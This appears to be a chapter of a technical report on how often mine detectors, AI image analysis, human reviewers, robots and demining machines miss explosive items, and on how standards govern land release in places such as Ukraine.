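The most direct evidence on missed items should come from land that people are already using. Surprisingly little such evidence exists, and much of it does not distinguish missed mines from other problems.

GICHD's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management of Mined Areas*, part of its 2005 study, reports that missed mines caused about one in four manual clearance accidents in a database of more than 400 records. These misses can have serious consequences for deminers' colleagues. The data can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because they count accidents, not the mines that deminers found or missed. GICHD also warns that the records may be biased and that some operators were reluctant to release data.

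National figures are even harder to interpret. Algeria declared in February 2017 that it had cleared all its known mined areas, but its army found and destroyed 668 "isolated" anti-personnel mines between December 2016 and October 2018, according to Landmine Monitor (2019). Burundi made its declaration in 2014 and found four more mines between 2017 and 2019. Some of these mines may have been in land that teams had searched, and others in places never recorded as mined. The Algerian count also starts about two months before the declaration.

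Keeley lists three main causes of residual risk: wrong boundaries, poor clearance and items below the specified depth. Only items left by poor clearance provide much evidence about a detector's miss rate within its task. To identify why an item found after clearance was left behind, investigators would need to know its depth and exact position, which ground the team had searched, and what equipment the team had used. Even then, a flood or a plough may have moved the item since the search.

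Even good records of later finds would not be enough to calculate the miss rate, because nobody knows how many missed items are yet to be found. Suppose a team cleared 95 mines from a district and residents found one more over the next ten years. If people discover half of all missed mines in that time, the team probably missed about two, and its miss rate was about 2%. If they discover only a tenth, the team probably missed about ten, and its miss rate was nearly 10%. The share they discover depends on how they use the land, so it would differ between a ploughed field and a forest.

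Keeley proposes using clearance records to quantify one part of the residual risk, the chance that items lie beyond the cleared boundary. Programmes would measure the distances between the items they found, calculate the standard deviation, and clear outwards by six standard deviations. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the chance that an item lies farther out is less than one in a million.

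However, a normal distribution may poorly describe how people lay mines. Without any assumption about the distribution, we can be sure only that at most one distance in 36 is more than six standard deviations from the average. Checking the one-in-a-million figure directly would take about three million independent distances with none beyond the limit, by the same 3/n rule. Keeley acknowledges that the method needs testing against real clearance data and does not suit areas with only one or two scattered mines.

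GICHD set two problems for its 2025 innovation award, one of which was to quantify residual risk. Valentine and Hartung (2025) entered *Applying the FAIR Model to Quantify Residual Risk in Humanitarian Land Release*, which adapts a method from information security. The method multiplies how often people encounter a leftover item by the chance that it harms them and by the resulting loss. The calculation is easy, but the frequency of encounters depends on how many items remain. Valentine and Hartung suggest using ranges where data are scarce. Their case studies are hypothetical.

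## Human review of what the model reports and what it passes over

A person usually checks a detector's output before anyone acts on it, so the team may miss more or fewer mines than the detector does, depending on what that person looks at. A reviewer who sees only the model's alarms can dismiss false ones but cannot recover a mine the model never reported.

### Checking alarms or searching again

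Suppose a field holds 100 mines and a model reports 90 of them. A reviewer checks each alarm and accepts 95% of the real ones, so the team finds 85.5 mines on average. As with the radar prescreener, the ten mines the model missed are lost, and the reviewer wrongly dismisses another 4.5 on average.

Now suppose the reviewer searches all the data without seeing the model's answers and finds 95% of the mines. If the team investigates everything that either of them reports, and their misses are independent, it misses 10% × 5% = 0.5% of the mines and finds 99.5%. If a supervisor accepted only the reports on which both agreed, the team would again find only 85.5%.

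The model's and the reviewer's misses are unlikely to be independent. Suppose four of 100 mines lie under leaves, where neither can see them, but the model still finds 90 mines and the reviewer 95, all among the 96 that are visible. Together they miss about 4.1 mines, compared with 0.5 if all their misses were independent. With only two hidden mines, they would miss about 2.2. Testing the model and the reviewer separately would not reveal the difference, because their individual detection rates are the same in each case. Testers have to give both the same mines and count how many neither finds.

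Teams confirm alarms to reduce digging. Suppose the model also raises 9,000 false alarms, 100 for each real one, and the reviewer rejects 80% of them. The dismissed alarms then include 7,200 harmless objects and 4.5 mines, or about one mine per 1,600 objects. That is well above the earlier threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the team should dig up the dismissed objects too. Dismissing alarms would be worthwhile only if the reviewer accepted at least 99.2% of the real ones, the same standard that the radar check had to meet.

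The table compares four designs. In the last three, the team investigates every alarm from the model, and the reviewer finds 95% of the mines in whatever they examine.

| Design | What the reviewer examines | Mines found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm confirmation | The model's alarms | 85.5 |
| Random audit | A random 10% of the ground where the model reported nothing | 91 |
| Referral | Places where the model was unsure, assumed to include six of its ten misses | 95.7 |
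| Full second search | All the data | 99.5, if misses are independent |

An audit recovers few mines, but unlike confirming alarms, it gives the team some evidence about what the model misses. If the model has missed ten mines, a 10% audit gives the reviewer a 63% chance of finding at least one.

Some medical screening already relies on alarm confirmation. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, ophthalmologists did not review images the software marked as negative, and detection fell significantly for two of the three diseases. A more cautious threshold recovered part of the loss for diabetic retinopathy with little extra work, but recovered little for macular degeneration even with much more work. The researchers suggest also sending doctors the uncertain cases or the borderline negatives.

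### How a model expresses uncertainty

Referral needs a measure of the model's uncertainty. One common method is Monte Carlo dropout, the technique mentioned earlier of running the same image through a network repeatedly with random parts switched off. N runs give N slightly different outputs y₁, y₂, and so on. The average ȳ is the model's answer, and the variance

(1/N) × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

is the measure of uncertainty. An ensemble does something similar with several separately trained networks. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that ensembles make training much more complex, whereas Monte Carlo dropout requires no change to it.

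A team can then send every image with a variance above some limit to a person. But variance measures disagreement between runs, so it is low when the model is consistently wrong. If all 100 runs give a mine a score of 1%, the variance is zero and nobody looks at the image. This can easily happen when the mine resembles something the network learned to ignore during training. An ensemble can make the same error if its members learned from the same images. With drone detectors, there may also be no uncertain report to review if the software draws no box around a mine.

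Lekhak and colleagues' tests of an ordnance classifier on simulated images show how hard it is to set the limit. They ran each image through the classifier 100 times. It recognised one clean image correctly, with a variance of 0.222. They then altered the image in ways designed to fool the classifier but too slight for a person to notice. The smallest alteration produced a wrong answer with a variance of 0.278, barely higher, and four stronger ones produced wrong answers with variances from 0.434 to 5.614. The classifier also recognised a noisy image correctly, with a variance of 0.839. A limit of 0.6 would therefore send the correctly classified noisy image for review and let three of the five wrong answers through.

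These few examples do not show what share of errors referral would catch. All four of the classifier's categories were also types of ordnance, so its errors were confusing one munition with another, not mistaking a mine for a stone. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how well the method works in new surroundings, where drone detectors miss the most items.

### When the reviewer's answers change the search

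A reviewer's confirmations can also help the software find the next mine. In *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and Ientilucci (2026) simulated this on a drone image containing seven visible PFM-1 mines. The software began with a target spectrum measured on the ground and proposed the six most mine-like places. Whenever the simulated reviewer confirmed a mine, the software replaced the target spectrum with the average spectrum of the confirmed mines in the image. It then proposed six more places.

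The researchers compared five ways of scoring how closely a pixel matches the target spectrum. Two of them use the spectral angle, which compares the shapes of two spectra without allowing for how the background varies.

| Scoring method | Reviews to find the first mine | Five mines | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive coherence estimator | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Constrained energy minimization | 7 | 17 | 22 |
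| Matched filter | 16 | 27 | 38 |
| Spectral angle, uncentred | 1 | 9 | 2,897 |
| Spectral angle, centred | 3 | 136 | 4,558 |

The simulation ended when the reviewer had confirmed all seven mines, but a real team would not know that there were seven. With the uncentred spectral angle, the reviewer confirmed six mines within 36 reviews and then saw more than 2,800 harmless places before the last one. A team that stopped after 200 harmless places in a row, as the munitions crews described earlier did, would have missed it. Stopping too early can also make a good method look useless, since none of the first 15 places the matched filter proposed contained a mine.

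The simulated reviewer used the correct labels and so never made a mistake. A real reviewer who recognised 95% of mines would have only a 70% chance of confirming all seven. The software never proposes the same place twice, so a wrong dismissal would be final unless the team changed that rule.

### Searching for things that are rarely there

The calculations so far use a fixed detection rate for the reviewer, but people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites a laboratory experiment in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. A reviewer who finds 95% of mines in a test where mines are common might therefore find 70% in real work. Alarm confirmation would then find only 63 of the 100 mines, while a full,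 independent second search would still bring the total to 97. However, mines are rarer in raw imagery than among alarms, so the reviewer may miss a larger share of them in the full search.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from other objects about as well as when targets were common, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. This shift was large, and radiologists and airport security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true shift may be somewhat smaller than the average, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

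The shift was stronger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Deminers get similar feedback when they dig up a nail and learn that another alarm was harmless, which happens perhaps a hundred times for every mine. The experiments involved radiologists, security officers and ordinary volunteers, so it is uncertain how strongly this affects deminers, who have good reason to fear a miss.

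One remedy is to make targets less rare by planting some. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students searching for letters. In an experiment with 32 students, adding displays with known targets and feedback raised detection of the other targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without significantly more false alarms. In another experiment, students looked for two letters, and planting only one of them did not improve detection of the other. Planting photographs of PFM-1s might therefore help reviewers find PFM-1s but not submunitions.

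The evidence from other experiments is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce these misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted images did not improve detection beyond what two screeners achieved. But planted images also measure performance during real work, as blind seeds in the ground do, and software can easily add hundreds of them. Some should go where the model has raised no alarm, since otherwise they test only how well the reviewer confirms alarms.

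### Relying on the computer's marks

A second search is much less useful if the reviewer can see the model's answers. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten British breast-screening readers examine the same 60 cases twice, six weeks apart, the second time with marks from an AI system. In the 14 cancer cases that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. If a mine reviewer found only 39% of the ten mines that the model missed, the model and reviewer together would find 93.9 of the 100 mines instead of 99.5.

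Blind trust in the software does not explain all of this study's results, because readers correctly cleared more of the 14 harmless cases that the AI had wrongly flagged when they saw its marks (39%) than when they did not (21%). This improvement and the drop in detection both meant that readers sent fewer women for further tests. Since every reader also worked without AI first, some of the drop may reflect a general shift between the two sessions.

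The researchers recommend that developers concentrate on reducing the AI's misses, since readers may dismiss its false alarms. Cases with more marks also take longer to read. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report on the study, gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

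Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

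| Readers' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

People do not always defer to software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

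One remedy is to have reviewers answer before they see the marks, provided they always see the marks afterwards. Kunar trained 20 students to find cancers in mammograms. The students missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first and then always saw the computer's marks than when the marks appeared from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. In a separate experiment, the marks were optional after the first answer. Students looked at them for only 34% of images and missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically.

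Reviewers may also search less carefully if they expect the computer to catch what they miss. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people covered less of the image on the first pass when they knew the computer's marks would follow. A demining team could limit this effect by recording each reviewer's first answer and letting reviewers add reports on the second look but not remove any.

Supervisors could also require a written reason for every dismissed alarm, though I found no experiment that shows whether this reduces misses. The closest evidence comes from *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, in which trainee radiologists recorded why they revised an assessment after seeing the AI's output. When they changed a rating, they sometimes cited a finding they had overlooked and sometimes greater trust in the AI. When they changed only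 their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI. Such records could help a supervisor see who is re-examining images and who is just accepting the software's output. They would be more useful if a team also dug up a sample of the dismissed objects, as munitions crews do to check an analyst's predictions.

### Fatigue and rotation

Concern about tired searchers goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes and aircraft after about 45. At the demining organisation MgM, deminers work in pairs, one searching and one watching, and swap every 30 minutes because "no-one can concentrate for longer than 30 minutes".

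Large studies of real work give less reason to set a fixed time limit. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed mammograms from 1.07 million women, read by 360 specialists. Cancer detection did not fall over sessions of up to 200 women, which took most readers more than two hours. Readers became faster, and the share of women they called back fell from 4.66% at the start of such a session to 3.24% at the end. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also cite an airport study in which screeners who could work for up to an hour, taking breaks when they chose, found as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes.

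These results support letting image analysts choose their own breaks. They apply much less to deminers using detectors, who have to keep moving them correctly over the ground, often in heat and heavy protective clothing. Swapping roles is an easy precaution for deminers, even without proof that 30 minutes is the right interval. It provides a second search only if the new deminer goes over the same ground.

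### What training did for detector operators

Research on people who look for mines is scarcer. Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), which surveys and clears land in Ukraine, has compared surveys with and without AI-assisted analysis of drone images. NPA's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* reports that in one year the assisted surveys covered 13.4% of sites but accounted for 76.4% of the confirmed hazardous areas NPA identified. NPA does not claim that the software caused the difference. If NPA used the software mainly where it already expected contamination, the figures would look similar even if the software added nothing. The figures also include only what the surveys found, so they don't measure how much the analysts missed.

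There is much better evidence for hand-held detectors. In *Mine detection expertise and training based on expert skill*, Staszewski (2002) studied soldiers using the US Army's standard metal detector. In a 1991 army test, soldiers had found only 3% of the stand-ins for the M14, a small plastic mine with very little metal. Staszewski recorded two veteran operators who did far better, then worked out how their technique differed from what the army taught and built a training course around it.

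Twenty combat engineers who had just finished the army's training found 57% of the test targets and 16% of the M14 stand-ins. After 12 to 15 hours of the new training, the trained group found 94% of all targets. Staszewski describes this as three times the control group's rate, which would put the control group at about 31%. That is well below the 57% at the start, so the before-and-after comparison is easier to interpret. Eight of the trained soldiers then searched for real mines with disabled fuzes under a gravel road. They found 97% of the mines, including every M14, and each soldier found at least 90%.

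The soldiers used the same model of detector throughout, so the signals from most of the missed mines must have been there all along. Testers should therefore check how well they trained the operators before concluding that an instrument cannot detect a certain mine, or that software outperforms people. Jayatilaka, Sengeh and colleagues explain in *PETALS* that novice deminers have to learn to handle the detector, interpret its sounds and build a mental picture from them. A reviewer who receives only a list of alarms cannot use most of these skills.

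Staszewski reports in *Cognitive Models of Human Expertise and their Scientific and Practical Value* that the US Army adopted the training. Shorter courses may not work as well. Eleven non-commissioned officers who had only three to four hours of practice improved less, especially at finding the targets with the least metal, although heavy rain may also have affected their results.

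## Robots that search, and robots that touch the ordnance

A deminer carries a hand-held detector, cuts back the grass, uncovers the item and sometimes destroys it. Machines usually do these jobs separately, and a mistake has different consequences in each. If a robot carries a sensor past a mine without detecting it, the mine stays in the ground, where a farmer could later come across it. A machine that churns up the soil also leaves mines behind, but a team normally searches the ground afterwards. A robot that handles an item wrongly can set it off immediately.

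Ukraine already uses remote-controlled machines to process soil, but many of the ground robots for finding and handling ordnance are still being tested. *우크라 지뢰 제거에 드론·AI 투입…위험한 작업도 원격으로* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, cites an October 2026 Guardian report that technology developed during the war, including drones, AI and remote-controlled equipment, was helping to find and remove mines there.

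### Robots that carry a sensor

A ground robot can hold a sensor closer to the soil than a drone can, and a robotic arm can look under leaves from several angles. *MineInsight* (Malizia, Hamesse and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset recorded with such a robot, which carried eight cameras and two laser scanners. The robot drove along three tracks, each about 15 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, through fallen leaves and undergrowth. The researchers had laid out 15 inert mines and 20 harmless objects, such as cans and bottles.

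The robot took three to four minutes to drive along a track and back at 0.2 metres per second, and 19 to 22 minutes when it stopped about every metre to sweep its arm from side to side. A hectare would take about 90 hours with the stops and 16 without. Seeing the ground from more angles should reveal some mines that a leaf hides from one side, but the researchers did not measure how many.

Malizia and colleagues tested a YOLOv8 detector trained on SULAND, the dataset of PFM-1 and PMA-2 mines described earlier, and it did not detect mines reliably. They attribute this to the vegetation, the litter and the wider range of mines. SULAND's labelling errors probably contributed too. The team's new dataset is also limited, because they recorded all of it in one late-autumn campaign under cloudy skies.

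Other robots carry sensors that respond to the explosive itself. Developers presented two in May 2026 at GICHD's *5th Meeting of the Mine Action Innovation Technical Group* (2026). Gamma Reality, an American company, has mounted a neutron generator on a wheeled robot. The neutrons make buried material emit gamma rays, which reveal the proportions of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. The software classifies the result as "mine" or "no mine", so an operator doesn't have to interpret it. The system takes about 15 seconds to detect an anti-personnel mine 15 centimetres down.

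At that speed, the robot could check all 1,919 alarms in the invented hectare in eight hours, not counting travel, whereas digging them up would take about 480 hours. The company reported no false positives in about 30 samples, which is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 10%. The miss rate matters more because, as with the radar check, the team could leave rejected alarms undug only if the sensor detected about 99% of mines. Supporting that figure would require testing the sensor on about 300 mines without a miss. At the time of the meeting, the company had not yet tested its prototype on real explosives.

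The other robot, used by the Spanish company MION Technologies, collects vapour. Each minute, it draws in 300 litres of air and covers about 4 square metres, so a hectare would take about 42 hours. The analyser is still in a van. If each sample covers a minute of driving, a positive result only narrows the search to about 4 square metres. At a Swedish military test centre, MION's equipment detected a mine that had been in the ground for 12 hours, but the company presented individual successes like this one without giving a detection rate.

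None of these results shows that a robot can search a minefield unsupervised, though autonomous driving is more advanced. In *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, Mukhina (2026) reports that a Ukrainian military robot covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. It followed a route that troops had scanned beforehand, which left the crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones.

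### Gaps between search lanes

A robot usually searches a field in parallel lanes. If two neighbouring lanes are too far apart, the sensor never passes over the strip between them. Any mine in that strip is missed, however accurate the classifier is, because the classifier receives no data from there.

Suppose a sensor covers a strip 100 centimetres wide and the planned lanes are 90 centimetres apart, so neighbouring strips overlap by 10 centimetres. If one lane runs 25 centimetres too far left, it leaves a 15-centimetre gap on its right. Over a 100-metre lane, that leaves 15 square metres unsearched.

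Usually every lane is slightly off course. If the lanes' sideways errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation σ of 10 centimetres, the distance between neighbouring lanes has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 14 centimetres. A gap opens wherever this distance exceeds the planned distance by more than the overlap. The table gives the average results for a square hectare searched at 0.2 metres per second, the speed of the MineInsight robot.

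| Planned overlap | Lanes | Hours of driving | Ground never scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100 | 13.9 | 5.6% |
| 10 cm | 111 | 15.4 | 2.2% |
| 20 cm | 125 | 17.4 | 0.6% |
| 30 cm | 143 | 19.8 | 0.1% |

With a 10-centimetre overlap, even a perfect sensor and classifier would miss 2.2% of mines on average, more than five times the 0.4% that the 99.6% goal allows. Widening the overlap to 30 centimetres would nearly eliminate these misses and add about four and a half hours of driving, which is little compared with the 475 hours the team would spend digging up false alarms.

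A position log reveals gaps only if the recorded positions are right. If satellite positioning is off by 50 centimetres in the same direction all day, the lanes still fit together, but the whole search shifts sideways and leaves a half-metre strip unsearched along one edge of the field. The map shows that strip as covered. If the error changes overnight, a similar gap can open between one day's lanes and the next day's. The log also misses a gap when a robot steers around a bush and the software records the planned route instead of the actual one.

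Teams can look for gaps in a robot's coverage by planting small metal pieces at random, as Trevelyan proposed for manual lanes. If 2.2% of the ground is unscanned, a team needs about 135 pieces for a 95% chance that at least one lies in a gap. Checking the robot's position against fixed markers in the field would probably expose a steady offset much sooner.

### Machines that process the ground

Flails beat the soil with hammers on spinning chains, and tillers cut into it with a toothed drum. Both are meant to set off mines or break them up, and they also remove vegetation that gets in deminers' way. Ukraine has 316 demining machines, according to *Ukraine’s fleet of demining machines exceeds 300 units* by the country's Ministry of Defence. One model in service is the Swedish ScanJack 3500, which weighs 40 tonnes. *Swedish ScanJack Demining Machines Help Ukraine’s Engineers Clear 93 Hectares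 of Farmland* by Kohanets describes an army engineer brigade using it in the Kharkiv region.

People control many of these machines remotely. Reuters' *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines* (2026) describes an operator near Kyiv who sits in a steel cage, wears virtual-reality glasses and guides a customised excavator with a joystick from a few metres away. The machine digs up soil containing unexploded ordnance and feeds it into a grinder.

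Remote control protects the operator but does not make the machine more thorough. A photograph in *HMA Global SOPs 2018 Chapter 8* (2018), a set of demining procedures, shows two wrecked machines. One is a tank with mine rollers, and *Generic SOPs Chapter 7* dates its loss to 1993, when an anti-tank mine breached the hull and killed someone inside. The other is a 32-ton radio-controlled cultivator, which another anti-tank mine wrecked in 2003 without injuring anyone. Both machines had exposed or detonated some anti-tank mines but left behind all the smaller anti-personnel mines and various other munitions.

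A mine can survive mechanical clearance for several reasons. A hammer may pass beside it or throw it onto ground the machine has already processed. The tool may pass above the mine where the surface dips. A blow can also break the casing without detonating the explosive, leaving the fuze and the charge in different places. Shells and submunitions often have fuzes that do not respond to pressure from above.

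Lebanon's national standard, LMAC's *NMAS 09.50 Mechanical Demining* (2020), notes that machines built to detonate pressure-activated mines "rarely achieve this reliably" and very rarely set off other munitions. Where a team expects explosive hazards, the standard therefore requires a follow-up search before anyone declares land cleared after using these machines. Lebanon uses them mainly to cut vegetation and loosen soil ahead of deminers and dogs. They can also help establish the extent of a low-threat area if they reliably reach a depth of 15 centimetres.

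If a machine clears 95% of mines, as GICHD's Cambodian model assumed, one mine in 20 is left for the follow-up search. That search may be easier because the vegetation is gone, but the machine may have scattered metal fragments that cause more false alarms, or pushed a surviving mine deeper. If the follow-up covers the entire area, it can still find mines left behind because the operator skipped a strip or made a pass that was too shallow. If the team checks only where the machine caused an explosion, it will not find the mines that failed to explode.

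Ukrainian Demining Services, a private operator, follows its remote-controlled Bozena machines with people who search the ground by hand with metal detectors, according to Icarus Complex Magazine. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine threw out the international rulebook after firefighters stood helpless* paraphrases Ihor Bezkaravainyi, Ukraine's deputy minister for demining, as saying that the machines identify mines and humans clear them. Machines do destroy some mines, so this understates their role, but it is a sound rule for deciding when land is ready for use.

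In *Deminers race to keep up with military technology* (de Bray, 2026), Paul Heslop, who heads UNMAS in Ukraine, suggests that AI and sensors could determine whether a field is free of mines, and that old-fashioned rollers could then cross it to convince farmers that a tractor can follow safely. A pass without an explosion is some evidence against working pressure mines along the roller's path, but much weaker evidence against other munitions, so it could give a farmer more confidence than the search justifies.

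Military demining speeds do not apply to humanitarian work. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *30 km déminés en deux nuits* that ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps demined 30 kilometres in two nights, a job that would have taken two companies of deminers about a week. An army on the offensive may accept a path that most vehicles survive. If the robots cleared a path 4 metres wide, they covered only 12 hectares, and the land on either side would still need clearance.

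The effect on humanitarian clearance is harder to isolate. Mine Action Review's *Clearing CMR 2026 Ukraine* (2026) reports that clearance of areas with cluster munitions in Ukraine rose almost fourfold between 2024 and 2025, and attributes the increase to more staff as well as more machines, drones and remote sensors.

### Why surviving a pull no longer shows that an item is safe

Disposal teams have long moved a suspicious item from a distance before touching it, for example with a hook and a long rope. Most booby traps went off when someone lifted or pulled the object, so an item that did not explode when pulled was probably safe to approach.

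Hewitson and Timtchenko (2026), in *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age*, argue that this inference no longer holds because of electronic fuzes. A device can now respond to proximity, a change in the magnetic field, disturbance or a combination of these, immediately or after a programmed delay. The POM-3, an anti-personnel fragmentation mine, has a seismic probe that detects nearby movement. Even some TM-62M anti-vehicle mines, a Cold War design, now contain programmable fuzes.

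Surviving a pull is weaker evidence that an item is safe if some triggers respond to something else or fire after a delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one item in ten has a trigger that could kill the person who picks it up. If a pull sets off 99% of those triggers, an item that survives has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If half of the triggers respond to something else or fire after a delay, the chance is 5.3%, roughly 50 times higher. Pulling again adds little, because a trigger that didn't respond to the first pull probably won't respond to the second. Waiting helps only if the team waits longer than the longest possible delay, which it may not know.

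The safest response is to use a camera on a drone or robot to identify the item before anyone goes near it. But approaching the item can set it off. Heslop told de Bray that some mines react to a detector's magnetic field. A robot may also trigger a mine, because it contains steel and motors and shakes the ground as it moves. Losing a robot is far better than losing a person, but the explosion can still wreck a house the team was trying to save.

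Identifying ordnance is also less useful than it used to be. An image classifier could correctly label a TM-62M, and the operator still wouldn't know which fuze was inside. Confirming the fuze may require partly dismantling the mine, which can detonate it. The class label that researchers score in their benchmarks therefore omits the fuze type, which is what a disposal team most needs to know.

Simone Santoro, a researcher at the Italian agency ENEA, told GICHD's meeting that disposal is relatively well understood and that detection is the bottleneck. His remark about disposal was about devices that a team has already located and confirmed, and electronic fuzes make confirmation harder, so his view conflicts less with Hewitson and Timtchenko's than it seems to. They add that humanitarian agencies have not yet encountered many of the most dangerous combinations, which are mostly in areas where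 fighting continues. Santoro's view probably still holds for older minefields.

Destroying an item where it lies avoids moving it. Heslop says remotely controlled drones or robots can neutralise mines on the surface with a small charge or a flare. If the charge fails, the operator has a damaged item in an unknown state, and the lack of an explosion is again poor evidence that it is safe. A robot can return for another attempt, but the team has to keep people away in the meantime.

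Robots that pick up ordnance are at an earlier stage. At trials in Ukraine in June 2026, a drone used AI to build a 3D model of a destroyed building and mark the ordnance in it. A ground robot with a mechanical arm then cleared a path and removed the items. This was the first live demonstration of the whole process, according to Odessa Journal's *Drones, robots and AI trialed in Ukraine’s humanitarian demining exercise* (2026). The organisers had prepared the test site, and one successful demonstration is little evidence of how often the robot would drop or overlook an item.

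Errors can also arise when one machine passes a location to another. Positions from drone images can be off by a metre or two, as in Karwandyar's study, so a robot sent to such a position has to find the mine again before its wheels or arm touch it. Colonel Ruslan Berehulia of Ukraine's defence ministry, quoted by UNDP (2026), therefore judges effectiveness partly by how quickly drone data reach the deminers and how well robots work with heavy machines.

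### The work that people still do

People still carry out the follow-up search, because nobody has shown that robots miss few enough items to replace them. They also work where large machines cannot easily go. In the woods near the remote-controlled excavator, Reuters reported, a deminer crouched to search by hand for a possible anti-personnel mine.

A person also decides whether to move an item, destroy it in place or leave it alone for a while. That choice depends on what an explosion would damage and on things a camera may not show, such as which fuzes local forces have been using. Software can suggest an option, but a wrong choice may be impossible to correct. An operator at a safe distance can stop and ask a specialist before the robot touches anything.

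Keeping that distance slows the work, and Hewitson and Timtchenko expect proper precautions against the new fuzes to cause significant delays and raise costs. A team could limit the delay by reserving the strictest procedure for areas where electronic fuzes are plausible, but only if it has good records of which weapons the armies used there. UN News' *Civilian dangers multiply as drones transform Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026) reports that drones now scatter submunitions that explode after a delay or lie hidden until someone triggers them, so the areas that need the strictest procedure may extend well beyond the old front lines.

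## Who may rely on a detector, and for which decisions

National authorities decide how the results of a search may be used, whether a drone, a robot or a person carries it out. A detector that helps a survey team choose where to look may be much too unreliable for deciding where a farmer can safely plough. International standards guide the authorities, but have only recently begun to cover drones.

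### International guidance and national rules

The International Mine Action Standards (IMAS) are mostly guidance. GICHD, which manages them for UNMAS, describes them as the main guide for national standards, which operators must follow. Sri Lanka's *SLNMAS 04* (2024), for example, builds on IMAS but sets its own minimum requirements for releasing land. GICHD also publishes technical notes, which look like standards but are only advice.

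An operator needs accreditation from the authority before it can survey or clear land. The authority checks that the operator has competent staff, suitable equipment and approved procedures, and then monitors the work. The authority can therefore approve a detector for one purpose and refuse it for another.

The standard on land release changed in January 2026. UNMAS's *29th International Meeting of Mine Action National Directors and United Nations Advisers* (2026), a summary of the field's main annual conference, describes the new edition as the first major revision since 2008. An authority can now release land when the evidence meets its national criteria, whichever activity produced that evidence. Under the new edition, remote sensing can also serve as technical survey if it has gone through proper trials. A drone flight could therefore help to reduce a hazardous area without anyone walking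 through it.

The revision settles less about the software that analyses the images. The 2019 edition did not mention AI, and UNMAS's account of the new edition describes no provision on AI. At the conference, the Libyan Mine Action Centre raised concerns about including AI in national standards while staying accountable to communities. Free Fields Foundation, a Libyan operator that first tried drones in 2016, was still waiting for guidance on accreditation, minimum training and whether a drone survey is sufficient on its own.

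Rabie and Basto report that metal detectors are the only detection system with their own test protocol in the IMAS series. Authorities find it hard to authorise remote sensing without accepted test protocols. GICHD's workplan *Innovation Technical Group (ITG)* (2026) assigns a group to draft the first protocols for drone-mounted sensors. Until such protocols exist, an authority that wants to license an AI detector has to design its own test.

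### What counts as "all reasonable effort"

Under the 2019 edition, an operator has made all reasonable effort once further resources would be unreasonable in relation to the expected results. This resembles the c/L rule for setting thresholds, since more searching has to justify the resources it uses, but nobody has to quantify those resources or the expected results.

Each authority has to turn the principle into criteria. GICHD's technical note on the subject, *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021), gives examples:

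| Decision | Evidence that could be enough |
|---|---|
| Record a suspected area | A signed statement with a map, backed by two other witnesses |
| Confirm a hazardous area | One visible mine |
| Cancel land | Three years of cultivation to a depth of 10 centimetres, verified by the landowner and two other people |
| Reduce land | A detection dog has searched all of it, or deminers have cleared at least 25% |

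None of these criteria includes a miss rate. The 25% rule works well for a dense minefield and badly for scattered mines. If ten mines lie at random in an area, perfectly clearing a quarter of it has a 94% chance of finding at least one, but the chance falls to 25% if there is only one mine.

Copying this approach for drones would be risky. A single flight could satisfy a rule that a camera must cover 100% of the area, because it photographs every square metre, even where thick grass hides the ground. A useful criterion for AI would also have to specify the detection rate, the types of mine and the ground conditions.

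### Why a find needs less proof than an absence

A single mine shows that an area is contaminated, and a person can often confirm it by looking at the photograph. Showing that an area is free of mines requires a search that could have found a mine anywhere in it, and a person can't confirm that from a single photograph.

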